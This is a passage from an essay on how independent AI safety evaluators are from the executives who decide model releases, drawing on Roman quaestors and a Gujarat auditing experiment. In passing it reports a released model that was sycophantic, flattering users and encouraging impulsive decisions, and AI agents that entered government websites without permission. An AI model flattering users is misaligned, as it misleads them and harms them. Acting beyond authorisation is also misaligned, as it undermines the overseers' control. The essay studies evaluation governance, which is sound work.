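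Other developers also leave the decision with senior people, though they give less detail. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability, the company prepares a written argument that the model is safe enough, and a "corporate governance" body must accept that argument before general release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, lets a leadership team ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. None of these documents gives the people who run the tests the power to stop a release.

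### When staff object

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI overruled some of its own expert testers and released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Those testers had tried the update by hand and thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but it had done well on automated tests and users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI regretted the release within days and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

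In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had considered holding back an update because of testers' subjective impressions, but released it because its scores were good. It called this "the wrong call". The testers had not identified sycophancy, though. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

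Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone threatened the testers or asked them to soften their views. They reported their concerns, and the company listened but overruled them. Protecting them from dismissal would not have changed the decision. The power to delay the release might have helped, since a week spent finding out why the model felt wrong could have uncovered the problem. OpenAI later promised to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers looked good.

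About seventeen months later, the company did hold back a model after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company worried it might act without authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

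OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but the circumstances were also very different. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without permission, and industry leaders were due to meet the US president the next day. A release at that moment would have looked reckless. Executives chose to listen to the researchers, who, as far as the public record shows, had no more power to stop this release than the testers had in 2025.

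Many employees doubt that executives will keep choosing that way. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reports on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers who knew these models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

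OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The company said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what thousands of employees think. She also does not describe a case in which executives released a model over an evaluator's objection. Her report is therefore better evidence that staff distrust executives than that executives overrule evaluators. The distrust still matters because staff who expect executives to ignore warnings may stop writing them. Executives would then hear less bad news, even without having punished anyone for reporting it.

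Six days later Anthropic announced a substantial restriction, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but thinks that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

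The pause shows that executives can act on safety concerns even when no one can veto their decisions, but evaluators can't learn from it what would happen if they disagreed with the executives about when to end it.

### Should executives have the last word?

The first argument for leaving the decision with executives is accountability. If a release goes badly, the board, the courts and the public need to know who was responsible. A chief executive can answer for the whole decision, but a biologist who tests models for knowledge of dangerous viruses should not have to answer for more than the test.

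Executives also know things that evaluators do not. They may know that a competitor is about to release a similar model, that hospitals are waiting for this one, or that a new safeguard will be ready in a month. Evaluators with a veto might be too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster but rarely thank them for a useful product. If a company gave each of ten specialist teams a veto, one nervous team could stop everything.

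A veto could weaken an evaluator's independence. Someone who approves releases is taking part in management, which GAO counts as a threat to independence. Suppose an evaluator approves a model in March and finds in June that it is more dangerous than the tests suggested. To report this, the evaluator would have to admit to a bad decision as well as an incomplete test.

These are good reasons for not giving evaluators a permanent veto, but much weaker reasons for letting executives overrule the finding itself. An executive's knowledge of competitors and customers is relevant to whether a model should be released, but not to what it can do, such as help somebody make a weapon. Yet at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment", as well as deciding what to do about it. They need some such power,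 because an assessment can be careless or incomplete, but it would also allow them to send back a sound assessment until the evaluators produced a more convenient one.

The argument from accountability also assumes that somebody can see when executives went against advice. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and Anthropic sends the internal criticism to its board along with the decision, so at least the directors should be able to tell. But directors may not want to challenge a successful chief executive, and they share the company's interest in selling the product. Executives do know more than evaluators, but what they know includes the revenue forecast, which employees fear will count for too much.

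A limited power to delay would meet many of the objections on both sides. A lead evaluator who believed a release was dangerous could hold it for, say, two weeks. During that time the evaluator would write down their reasons, the chief executive would reply in writing, and the board would read both. After that the chief executive, who is accountable for the decision, could go ahead with the release.

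On the scale of the earlier example, the executive might lose 5 of the release's value of 100 through a short delay, but would lose 30 by forcing the evaluator out, so waiting would usually be better. The written objection could make going ahead worse for the executive, who would then be more tempted to get rid of an evaluator who seemed likely to object next time. The delay would also do more harm in a close race, where two weeks might mean losing a large customer or the lead. The limit would have to be strict, because an evaluator who could renew the delay every two weeks would in effect have a veto.

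## Who chooses the evaluator: election, lot and hiring

A superior who can choose his own evaluator may never need to overrule or dismiss one, because he can pick someone who is unlikely to object. Roman governors usually could not choose their quaestors. Voters elected the quaestors, the Senate decided which posts they would fill, and a random draw assigned each quaestor to a post. AI developers hire their own in-house evaluators and usually choose the outside ones too.

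### Election, decree and draw

*The quaestorship in the Roman Republic* reconstructs how quaestors received their posts and staff. After the elections, the Senate passed a decree setting out the quaestors' posts and the powers of each. The new quaestors drew lots for the posts when they took office on 5 December. Another draw, at the treasury, assigned their clerks and attendants, so a quaestor did not normally choose his own clerk either.

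The lot made it harder for a corrupt governor to find an accomplice. Suppose that four of the twenty quaestors each year would falsify accounts for any governor who asked. A governor who knew which ones they were and could choose his quaestor would take one of the four. With the lot, he would have a one in five chance of getting one. If he stayed for two years and received a new quaestor each year, the chance that both would cooperate would be about one in 25. These numbers are invented, and they ignore anything the governor might do to win over a quaestor once the quaestor had arrived.

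The drawback of this protection was that an honest governor ran the same one in five risk of receiving a crooked quaestor, whom he might have avoided if he had chosen his own.

The lot may also have affected how quaestors behaved before they had a post. When superiors choose their subordinates, an ambitious man gains from a reputation for being accommodating. Under the lot, that reputation could not get him a better posting, and he had no reason to feel indebted to his governor for the one he received.

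### Governors who asked for a particular man

The Senate could assign a quaestor directly if a governor asked for him, usually because of family ties or patronage. The best-known case is Mark Antony, whom voters elected in the autumn of 52 BC. Julius Caesar, then governor of Gaul, asked for him, and Antony set off before the Senate had passed the decree assigning him. According to Dickinson College Commentaries, the Senate passed it shortly afterwards, and the quaestors still unassigned drew lots on 5 December as usual.

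Years later, in *Philippics* 2.50, Cicero presented it as a scandal that Antony had gone to Caesar without a Senate decree, a lot or a law. The commentary considers this a minor impropriety because such decrees were routine. But if the Senate routinely approved these requests, the need for its approval can't have done much to stop a governor who wanted a friend to keep his accounts.

Cicero had compared chosen and allotted quaestors before, when he was about to leave Cilicia in the summer of 50 BC and had to put somebody in charge. The main candidates were his brother Quintus and his new quaestor, Caelius Caldus, who had been assigned to him by lot. In *Cicero’s Letters to Atticus, Book 6*, Cicero admits that Caldus was a mere boy, and perhaps a silly one with no self-control, but he left him in command anyway. Among his reasons, he noted that Pompey and Caesar had picked their quaestors,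 Quintus Cassius and Antony, without regard to the lot. Cicero did not want to insult a man properly assigned to him by lot, since the insult might make Caldus "act as a spy on any man I left in command".

Cicero evidently expected a resentful quaestor to watch his superior closely and perhaps report what he saw. He treated this scrutiny as a danger, though a modern auditor might think the treasury needed it, and he avoided it by giving Caldus the command.

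Cicero had also tried to befriend Caldus before they met. In *To C. Caelius Caldus*, a letter of June that year, he calls the result of the draw most welcome news and hopes that personal acquaintance will strengthen a connection that began by chance. Choosing a quaestor by lot did not stop a governor from befriending him afterward.

Pompey and Caesar, who got the quaestors they wanted, were the two most powerful commanders of the time. Two examples don't establish a pattern, especially as Cicero picked them to justify his own decision. But a governor generally needed influence in the Senate to get around the lot, and the governors with the most influence were also the hardest to hold to account by other means.

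### Bad luck in the draw

The lot did nothing to ensure that a quaestor was honest or capable. Before Caldus, Cicero's quaestor in Cilicia was Mescinius Rufus, who later objected to the accounts. Rufus was probably also assigned by lot. Cicero told Atticus that nobody thought Rufus fit to take charge of the province, because he was unsteady, loose-living and had "an itching palm". Cicero still let him oversee the accounts.

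Cicero writes that the consul Carbo was indignant when the lot gave him Verres, already notorious for luxury and laziness, as his quaestor. Carbo still treated him very generously, but Verres took the army's money and deserted. Cicero was prosecuting Verres and may have exaggerated Carbo's feelings, but he had less reason to mislead readers about the procedure. In his account, even a consul who disliked the result of the draw had to work with the quaestor he was given.

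A year later the lot assigned Marcus Piso to Lucius Scipio, another consul opposed to Sulla. Piso never touched the public money or joined Scipio's army. Cicero presents this as the honourable way to avoid serving a man whose politics one rejects, since Piso kept his opinions without betraying anyone who had trusted him. Refusing to serve kept Piso from taking part in wrongdoing, but it did not protect the money, because Scipio could presumably have someone else manage it. An AI evaluator who declines to work on a model has the same problem, because the company can assign a colleague who is less troubled by it.

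Hand-picking did not guarantee a governor a loyal quaestor either. When Dolabella's quaestor in Cilicia died, Dolabella replaced him with Verres, who was already on his staff. Cicero wonders whether being chosen created an even closer tie than being assigned by lot, but Verres later passed information to Dolabella's accusers and gave evidence against him. Verres was one unusually treacherous man, so his case does not show which method worked better, but it does show that a governor could not count on a quaestor's silence just because he had chosen him.

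### Who hires and pays AI evaluators

The company recruits its internal evaluators, sets their pay and decides what they will test. No outside body elects them or assigns them to a model. The company can therefore influence their findings long before anyone threatens an evaluator. Even managers who aren't cynical may hire people who seem easy to work with and promote the ones who are, and after several years the team may contain few people who would hold up a release.

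Hiring has an advantage over election and the lot, because an employer can check that candidates can do the work. Roman voters did not test candidates on bookkeeping. A developer that wanted honest bad news could also hire known critics. But outsiders would find it hard to tell this developer from one that had hired agreeable people with equally good qualifications.

An internal evaluator who owns shares in the company may also gain from a successful release, regardless of what any manager says. Former employees who move to outside organisations can have the same conflict, since shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. They recommend that the lead auditor in an outside audit hold no direct stake in the audited company, and that everyone else on the audit disclose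 any stake they hold.

An outside evaluator does not work for the developer, but the developer usually decides whether to grant access and often pays for the evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, a mixture of philanthropy and developers funds outside assessments. They want payment not to depend on the result, but do not think this is enough, because an evaluator may still believe that a harsh report will lose them the next contract. Even an evaluator funded entirely by charity needs access to the developer's next model, which the developer can refuse.

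Developers do not always disclose who tested a model. When they do not, the public cannot tell whether a company replaced an evaluator after a bad report, or approached several and hired the most lenient.

In other industries, auditors may have to limit the share of their annual fees that comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor specializing in advanced AI would struggle to meet that limit because there are so few developers. With five clients of equal size, it would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

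The paper also discusses ways to stop developers paying their evaluators directly. Insurers, large business customers, a regulator with a central fund, or the whole industry through a levy could pay instead. Insurers are an attractive option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, they care mainly about losses their policies cover, and might not pay to investigate a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed the policy limits. The paper does not recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence about how well they work. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

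### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which factories in the state of Gujarat could no longer choose or pay their environmental auditors. Under a court-ordered scheme dating from 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

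The scheme already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories could shop around for a favourable report. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

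The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into a reformed scheme for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
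- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

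Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They also tended to choose figures just below it. For particles in chimney smoke, the researchers counted how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| Plants | Auditors' readings in this range | Repeat readings in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed scheme | 39% | 14% |

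The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The researchers compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed scheme. So the firms' greater honesty there does not come from better auditors volunteering for the scheme. This is unusually direct support for treating independence as a feature of the post rather than of the person who holds it.

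Plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report.

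Randomly assigning auditors is the part of the reform that resembles the Roman lot. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement it caused, because every plant in the reformed scheme received the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. They have some evidence about other parts, but none about random assignment alone. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, and auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after the colleges had recently checked one of their plants. Neither finding comes from randomizing the measure itself, so both are weaker than the main result.

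The researchers argue that the parts depended on one another. Repeat readings would give auditors little reason to change if factories could still reward a reputation for leniency with more work. A higher fee would not help if nobody checked the work, because an auditor could keep the extra money or return some of it to the factory. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

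On this reasoning, Rome had only part of the reform. The governor did not choose the quaestor, and the urban quaestors examined the accounts. But the urban quaestors worked mostly from the returning official's own papers, whereas the engineering colleges went back to the factory and took new samples.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported this one, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and expert re-checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as part of what the researchers had tested. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that a permanent scheme might work less well if, for example, the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

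### Could a lot assign AI evaluators?

A company could draw lots among its own staff to decide who tests which model. This would stop a product manager from requesting a friendly evaluator, and it would cost almost nothing. But the company would still have hired everyone in the draw. Each draw would also be limited to people with the right expertise, since a biologist can't test a model's hacking ability. If the company employs only two people who can assess biological risks, the managers whose models they test will soon know them both.

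Drawing lots among outside organisations would better protect the evaluator's independence, since the developer would control neither the hiring nor the assignment. But few people are qualified. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, between 15 and 20.

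Choosing evaluators by lot can still help when the pool is small. If only two organisations can run a certain test and one of them is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick the lenient one every time, but a draw will assign it only half the time. A small pool does make it harder to keep evaluators independent of the developer, because each organisation would expect to draw the same company again before long, and its staff might hope to work there. Limits on consulting and a waiting period before changing jobs could help, but a long waiting period would shrink the pool further.

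Secrecy is a more serious objection. A developer would have to show an unreleased model to people it had not selected, some of whom might own shares in a competitor. One answer is to vet a panel of evaluators in advance and draw by lot only from that panel, much as Rome drew lots only among men who had already won an election. The developer could object to an evaluator with a clear conflict of interest, but somebody else would have to rule on the objection, because a developer that could reject as many names as it liked would in effect be choosing the evaluator.

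A randomly assigned evaluator might also be bad at testing that model. A newcomer who set up a test of dangerous abilities poorly would make the model look safer than it was, and the developer would have no reason to complain. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator might stay with one developer for two years instead of one release, though the evaluator and the developer's staff would also have more time to become friends.

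Random re-checks would need fewer specialists than random assignment of every test. Internal evaluators could still do most of the testing while outsiders repeated a fifth of it, as in Gujarat. If each test had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an evaluator who softened one result would face a 20% chance of a re-check on it, and one who softened ten would face about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a re-check on at least one. The developer would have to keep the exact model version and test settings, and the outsiders would need enough skill to recognise a softened result. Re-checks would also miss problems that could have been found only by tests nobody ran.

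Any such scheme would have to be compulsory. Factories in Gujarat risked being closed and losing their water and electricity if they did not submit an audit, but in each of the two years about 30% of the plants in the reformed scheme did not submit one. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, and others took the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily. A developer that drew a strict evaluator could decline the test and hire someone else, unless a law or a contract signed before the draw obliged it to accept the result.

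## Dismissal in Rome: the case of Publius Oppius

A governor who disliked the quaestor he had drawn by lot could send him home. The only governor known to have done so is Marcus Aurelius Cotta, who dismissed Publius Oppius from Bithynia, in what is now north-western Turkey, in about 73 BC. The case proves that governors had this power, but it is much weaker evidence that quaestors changed their accounts out of fear, because Cotta accused Oppius of crimes and nobody recorded what was in Oppius's accounts.

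### The quarrel and the two trials

Cotta was consul in 74 BC and took a fleet to Bithynia at the start of a war against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea. Mithridates defeated him near Chalcedon, now part of Istanbul, and Cotta retreated behind the town's walls after losing all 64 of his ships. He later besieged the port of Heraclea for two years and sacked it in 71 BC.

Cotta fell out with Oppius at some point in this campaign. According to Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* (1890), Oppius seems to have kept supplies meant for the soldiers, and he drew his sword when Cotta confronted him. Cotta dismissed him from the province and wrote to the Senate, formally accusing him of embezzlement and of trying to kill his commander. Cicero defended Oppius at his trial in 69 BC.

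Cotta had returned to Rome the year before to a hero's welcome, but Gaius Papirius Carbo then accused him of keeping plunder from the war. The court convicted Cotta and he lost his place in the Senate, according to *The Magistrates of the Roman Republic* (Broughton, 1952). The trial probably took place around 67 BC.

Cassius Dio's *Roman History* adds that the Romans rewarded Carbo with the honours of a former consul, although he had only been a tribune. Carbo later governed Bithynia himself and was no less corrupt than Cotta. Cotta's son prosecuted Carbo and won, according to Smith on the day the son first wore an adult's toga. Both prosecutors had personal motives, since Carbo was ambitious and Cotta's son had a grudge. Neither Dio nor Broughton mentions Oppius taking part in the case against Cotta.

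### Cotta's letter and Cicero's lost speech

Dio wrote nearly three centuries after the dismissal and gave it half a sentence. He gives the grounds as "bribery and suspicion of conspiracy", without explaining who had bribed Oppius or whom he was suspected of conspiring against. In the same passage, which is about Roman efforts to stop bribery, Dio observes that Cotta punished Oppius while making a large profit from Bithynia himself. Dio treats this as hypocrisy but doesn't suggest that Cotta dismissed Oppius to hide the profit.

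The historian Sallust was much closer to the events. He was about thirteen when they happened and wrote about them some thirty-five years later, but his *Histories* survive only as about five hundred fragments, most of them short. Broughton cites two for Oppius. Smith also cites Sallust, who is probably the source of the story of the drawn sword, since Dio does not mention a weapon. So little of the surrounding text survives that it is hard to know whether Sallust believed the story or was repeating Cotta's version.

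Cicero's speech for Oppius is now lost, but Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in the first century AD, knew it. His *Institutio Oratoria* uses the speech to show students how to attack a charge. One way is to call the charge arrogant, as in Oppius's case, where the accusation rested on a letter from Cotta. Cicero presumably argued that a governor should not expect a court to convict on his word alone. Quintilian also cites how Cicero discredited Cotta as an example of an orator's good judgement.

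Cicero also warned the jurors at length not to allow a prosecution of this kind against the equestrians, the wealthy class just below the senators, who supplied a third of the jury. This is puzzling, because Sulla had given every new quaestor a seat in the Senate, so Oppius ought to have been a senator. He may have been among the 64 senators the censors expelled in 70 BC, but this is only a guess.

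The modern summaries also disagree about what Oppius did. In his entry on Cotta, Smith writes that Cotta suspected Oppius of taking bribes from the enemy and accused him only after returning to Rome. Smith doesn't mention army supplies there. The entry also names the wrong general as commander of the main Roman army, so it may be the less reliable of the two summaries. The difference matters because selling the army's grain would be theft, while taking money from Mithridates would be treason.

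Where the accounts agree, their agreement may be weak evidence, because every later version of the charges may go back to the letter in which Cotta gave the Senate his side of the quarrel. The speech that answered the letter would be the most helpful document.

The verdict is unknown. Dio does not mention the trial, Quintilian discusses the arguments without giving the result, and neither Smith nor Broughton records one. Quintilian's praise does not show that Cicero won, because in the same passage he praises Cicero's defence of Milo, whom the jury convicted. None of these writers reports what became of Oppius.

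### Why did Cotta dismiss him?

Oppius may have deserved his dismissal. Cotta had lost his fleet and was fighting far from home. A quaestor who stole from the soldiers put the whole army at risk, and hardly any commander would keep a subordinate who had drawn a sword on him. Cotta also sent written accusations to the Senate, as an honest governor would, which gave Oppius specific charges to answer.

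The suspicious explanation is that Cotta accused Oppius to protect his own profits. Oppius looked after the public money, so he was better placed than almost anyone to notice if Cotta was taking some of it. By accusing him first, Cotta could make anything Oppius later said about him look like revenge. Cotta's letter also reached Rome well before he did, so for some time the senators could not question him about his accusations.

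The dates count somewhat against this explanation. Carbo prosecuted Cotta over plunder, and the scandal seems to have centred on Heraclea. Russo (2015), in *Caesar's Pro Bithynis and the Sack of Heraclea Pontica*, argues that Julius Caesar, a relative of Cotta's, probably gave a speech on behalf of the Bithynians when Cotta faced accusations over the sack. If Cotta dismissed Oppius in 73 BC, the year Broughton gives, Oppius had been gone for about two years when Heraclea fell and could not have recorded what Cotta took from it.

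Cotta may have been stealing earlier, and Dio's phrase about profits from Bithynia is broad enough to cover that. Cotta may also have preferred to have no quaestor beside him when he took a rich city. Broughton's lists for 72 and 71 BC name no successor to Oppius, but they lack most of the quaestors of those years, so one could easily have served without any record of him surviving.

Cotta's conviction is consistent with both explanations, because a governor who steals has a reason to remove an honest quaestor who might expose him, and also a dishonest one who is after the same money. The case that Cotta was protecting himself would be much stronger if there were evidence that Oppius had objected to something before Cotta accused him. None of these writers reports an objection, or says that Cotta removed him over an adverse account. It is a little more likely that Cotta had real grounds for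 the dismissal, because that explanation needs fewer assumptions, though most of the evidence for it probably comes from Cotta himself.

### What dismissal could not do

Cotta ended Oppius's service in Bithynia by dismissing him, but only a court could convict him. There, Cicero was free to attack Cotta's character as well as his evidence. A governor also could not take away the Senate seat that came with the quaestorship.

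Dismissing Oppius could not keep him quiet, because it sent him back to Rome, angry and familiar with the army's finances, perhaps three years before Cotta returned to defend himself. Oppius presumably still had to submit his accounts, since Verres had submitted his after deserting his consul. Disgracing his quaestor also did not protect Cotta from prosecution, if that was what he hoped.

Quaestors submitted their accounts after their service, when the governor could no longer dismiss them. He could dismiss a quaestor earlier, for arguing with him in the province or because he expected the accounts to be damaging, but he had to do so before he knew what they contained. AI evaluators are more exposed to dismissal over their findings, because they normally deliver them before a release, while they still work for the people who want the release.

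Losing the post did a quaestor fairly little harm. It was unpaid, and most of its value for his career came from having been elected. The governor's letter was the greater danger, because a charge of attempted murder would matter even to a quaestor who had only a month left to serve and might not mind going home early. Oppius waited about four years between his dismissal and his trial, at the age when other former quaestors were preparing to stand for higher office.

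Removing a quaestor could also harm those who did it. In about 105 BC, during a grain shortage, the Senate took responsibility for the supply away from Lucius Appuleius Saturninus, the quaestor at Rome's port of Ostia, and gave it to Marcus Scaurus, its leading member. *How to be a Quaestor after Sulla*, by Díaz Fernández and Pina Polo, cites Cicero's claim that resentment over this turned Saturninus into a popular politician. He became one of the Senate's most dangerous opponents.

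The Senate removed Saturninus, who had no governor over him, so his is not a second case of a governor dismissing his quaestor. But a governor who knew the story might have hesitated to humiliate a well-connected young man in public.

### How rare was it?

The surviving records mention only one dismissal in several centuries, but they are too thin to show that the power was rarely used. *The quaestorship in the Roman Republic* has entries for 301 quaestors down to 42 BC. Rome elected eight a year from about 227 BC and twenty a year after Sulla's reform, which comes to roughly 1,950 posts, ignoring any changes during the civil wars. The names of at least 85% of the men who held them are therefore lost. As Prag points out, commanders in the field normally had a quaestor with them, so there were many opportunities for a dismissal that no surviving text mentions.

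If the 301 were a fair sample, one dismissal among them would suggest six or seven among the 1,950. This assumes that historians would know if any of the 301 had been dismissed. But some are known only from a coin or an inscription, which would hardly mention a dismissal, so the number for whom the evidence would reveal one is certainly below 301. If that number were 60, a figure invented for illustration, the single known case would suggest more than thirty dismissals among the 1,950.

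The known quaestors are also not a fair sample. Men who later became consuls left more traces than men whose careers ended early, and a dismissed quaestor's career was more likely to end early. But scandals attract writers, and Oppius might be unknown if the best advocate in Rome had not defended him. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

A governor could also get rid of a quaestor without dismissing him. A quaestor's regular term was a year, so the governor could often just wait for it to end. Broughton's lists for Verres's time in Sicily show Publius Caesetius apparently taking over from Marcus Postumius at Syracuse after about a year. This was probably normal rotation, but the record would look the same if Verres had been glad to see Postumius go. A quaestor might also leave after a quarrel, as the elder Cato may have done when he broke with Scipio Africanus.

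Still, dismissal was arguably a weak threat. A governor who dismissed his quaestor had to explain himself to the Senate, and he made an enemy of somebody who knew a good deal about his spending. If these consequences deterred most governors, a quaestor could write honest accounts without much fear. But the small number of known dismissals is poor evidence for this view, because quaestors may have been too frightened to cause trouble.

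### Why counting dismissals is not enough

A simple model shows that even a complete list of dismissals might not reveal whether people were afraid. Suppose that 100 people each have an adverse finding about a superior, and each would lose 10 units of value if dismissed. Each also places some value on reporting, whether out of conscience or concern for their reputation, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 units. If *p* is the chance that reporting leads to dismissal, the expected loss from reporting is 10*p*. A person reports if they value doing so at more than 10*p*.

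If *p* is 0.8, the expected loss is 8. Only the 20 people who value reporting at more than 8 report, and their superiors dismiss 16 of them. If *p* is 0.2, the expected loss is 2, so four times as many people report, but their superiors still dismiss 16 of the 80.

In general 100(1 − *p*) people report and 100*p*(1 − *p*) lose their jobs:

| Chance of dismissal after reporting | People who report | People who stay silent | Dismissals |
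|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 1 |

The Roman record contains one known dismissal that may have been for reporting, or none if Oppius was simply a thief. Either count could mean that reporting was safe and almost everyone did it, or that it was so likely to lead to dismissal that almost nobody dared.

The model makes some strong assumptions:

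- Everyone has an adverse finding, and would lose the same amount by dismissal.
- Everyone knows the true chance of dismissal.
- Each person decides once, without watching what happens to the others, and reports either the whole finding or none of it.
- Superiors dismiss people only for reporting.

How well the number of dismissals indicates the risk depends mostly on how much a dismissed person loses. If the loss is 5 instead of 10, half the people report even when they are certain to be dismissed. Dismissals then rise steadily with the risk, from 18 when *p* is 0.2 to 48 when it is 0.8, so a low count indicates a low risk. If the loss is 20, the count is ambiguous again. There are 12 dismissals both when *p* is 0.2 and 60 people report, and when *p* is 0.3 and only 40 do. Once *p* reaches 0.5, nobody reports, so there are no dismissals. The count is therefore least informative when people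 have a lot to lose. How much a quaestor had to lose depended on whether he expected only to go home early or to be prosecuted as well.

People also act on the risk they believe they face, and they may misjudge it. Suppose everyone in the original model believes that *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.1. Only 20 people report, and superiors dismiss two of them, while the other 80 stay silent because of a danger that is mostly imaginary. One notorious case could create that belief. A young man who heard about Oppius's trial might have concluded that a governor's letter was enough to ruin a quaestor. After Cotta's conviction, he might have concluded instead that governors who dismissed their quaestors ended up convicted themselves.

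If people could soften a finding, dismissals would be even harder to interpret. Someone who leaves out the worst entry and reports the rest runs less risk than someone who reports everything, but would look to an outsider like someone who had reported freely.

The proportion of people who lose their jobs after reporting something damaging is more informative than the number of dismissals. It is 20% in one of the two original cases and 80% in the other. To calculate it for Rome, historians would need to know how many quaestors recorded something damaging about their governors and what happened to them afterwards, but almost none of the accounts survive. A modern company could count the adverse findings its staff submit and check what happened to the people who wrote them, but it would find it much harder to count the findings that nobody wrote down.

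## Dismissal at AI companies and the rules that limit it

A governor could send his quaestor home, but he could not abolish the quaestorship. Roman voters would elect new quaestors the next year, whatever he had thought of the last one. An AI company can dismiss an evaluator and can also close the team the evaluator worked in. It can use quieter methods too:

- It can move the evaluator to other work at the same pay, so that somebody else runs the tests or nobody does.
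- It can restrict the evaluator's access to a model, or cut the computing power available for tests.
- It can disband the team and spread its members around the company, which leaves no post for a successor to fill.

Cutting an evaluator's computing power can change a finding even if the evaluator keeps the job. In the earlier example of a practice computer network, the model could reach the warning level with ten attempts but not with one. An evaluator who lost nine-tenths of the computing budget might be able to run only single attempts, and would accurately report that the model stayed below the warning level.

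Outsiders are less likely to notice measures short of dismissal, such as moving an evaluator to another team. A dismissed evaluator may sue or talk to journalists, but one who is moved on the same salary has less reason to complain and probably a weaker legal claim.

### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

No well-known case proves that an AI company removed an evaluator over an unfavorable test result, though one former xAI employee alleges that xAI did. Most of the other disputes were about a research paper, a security warning or a product decision.

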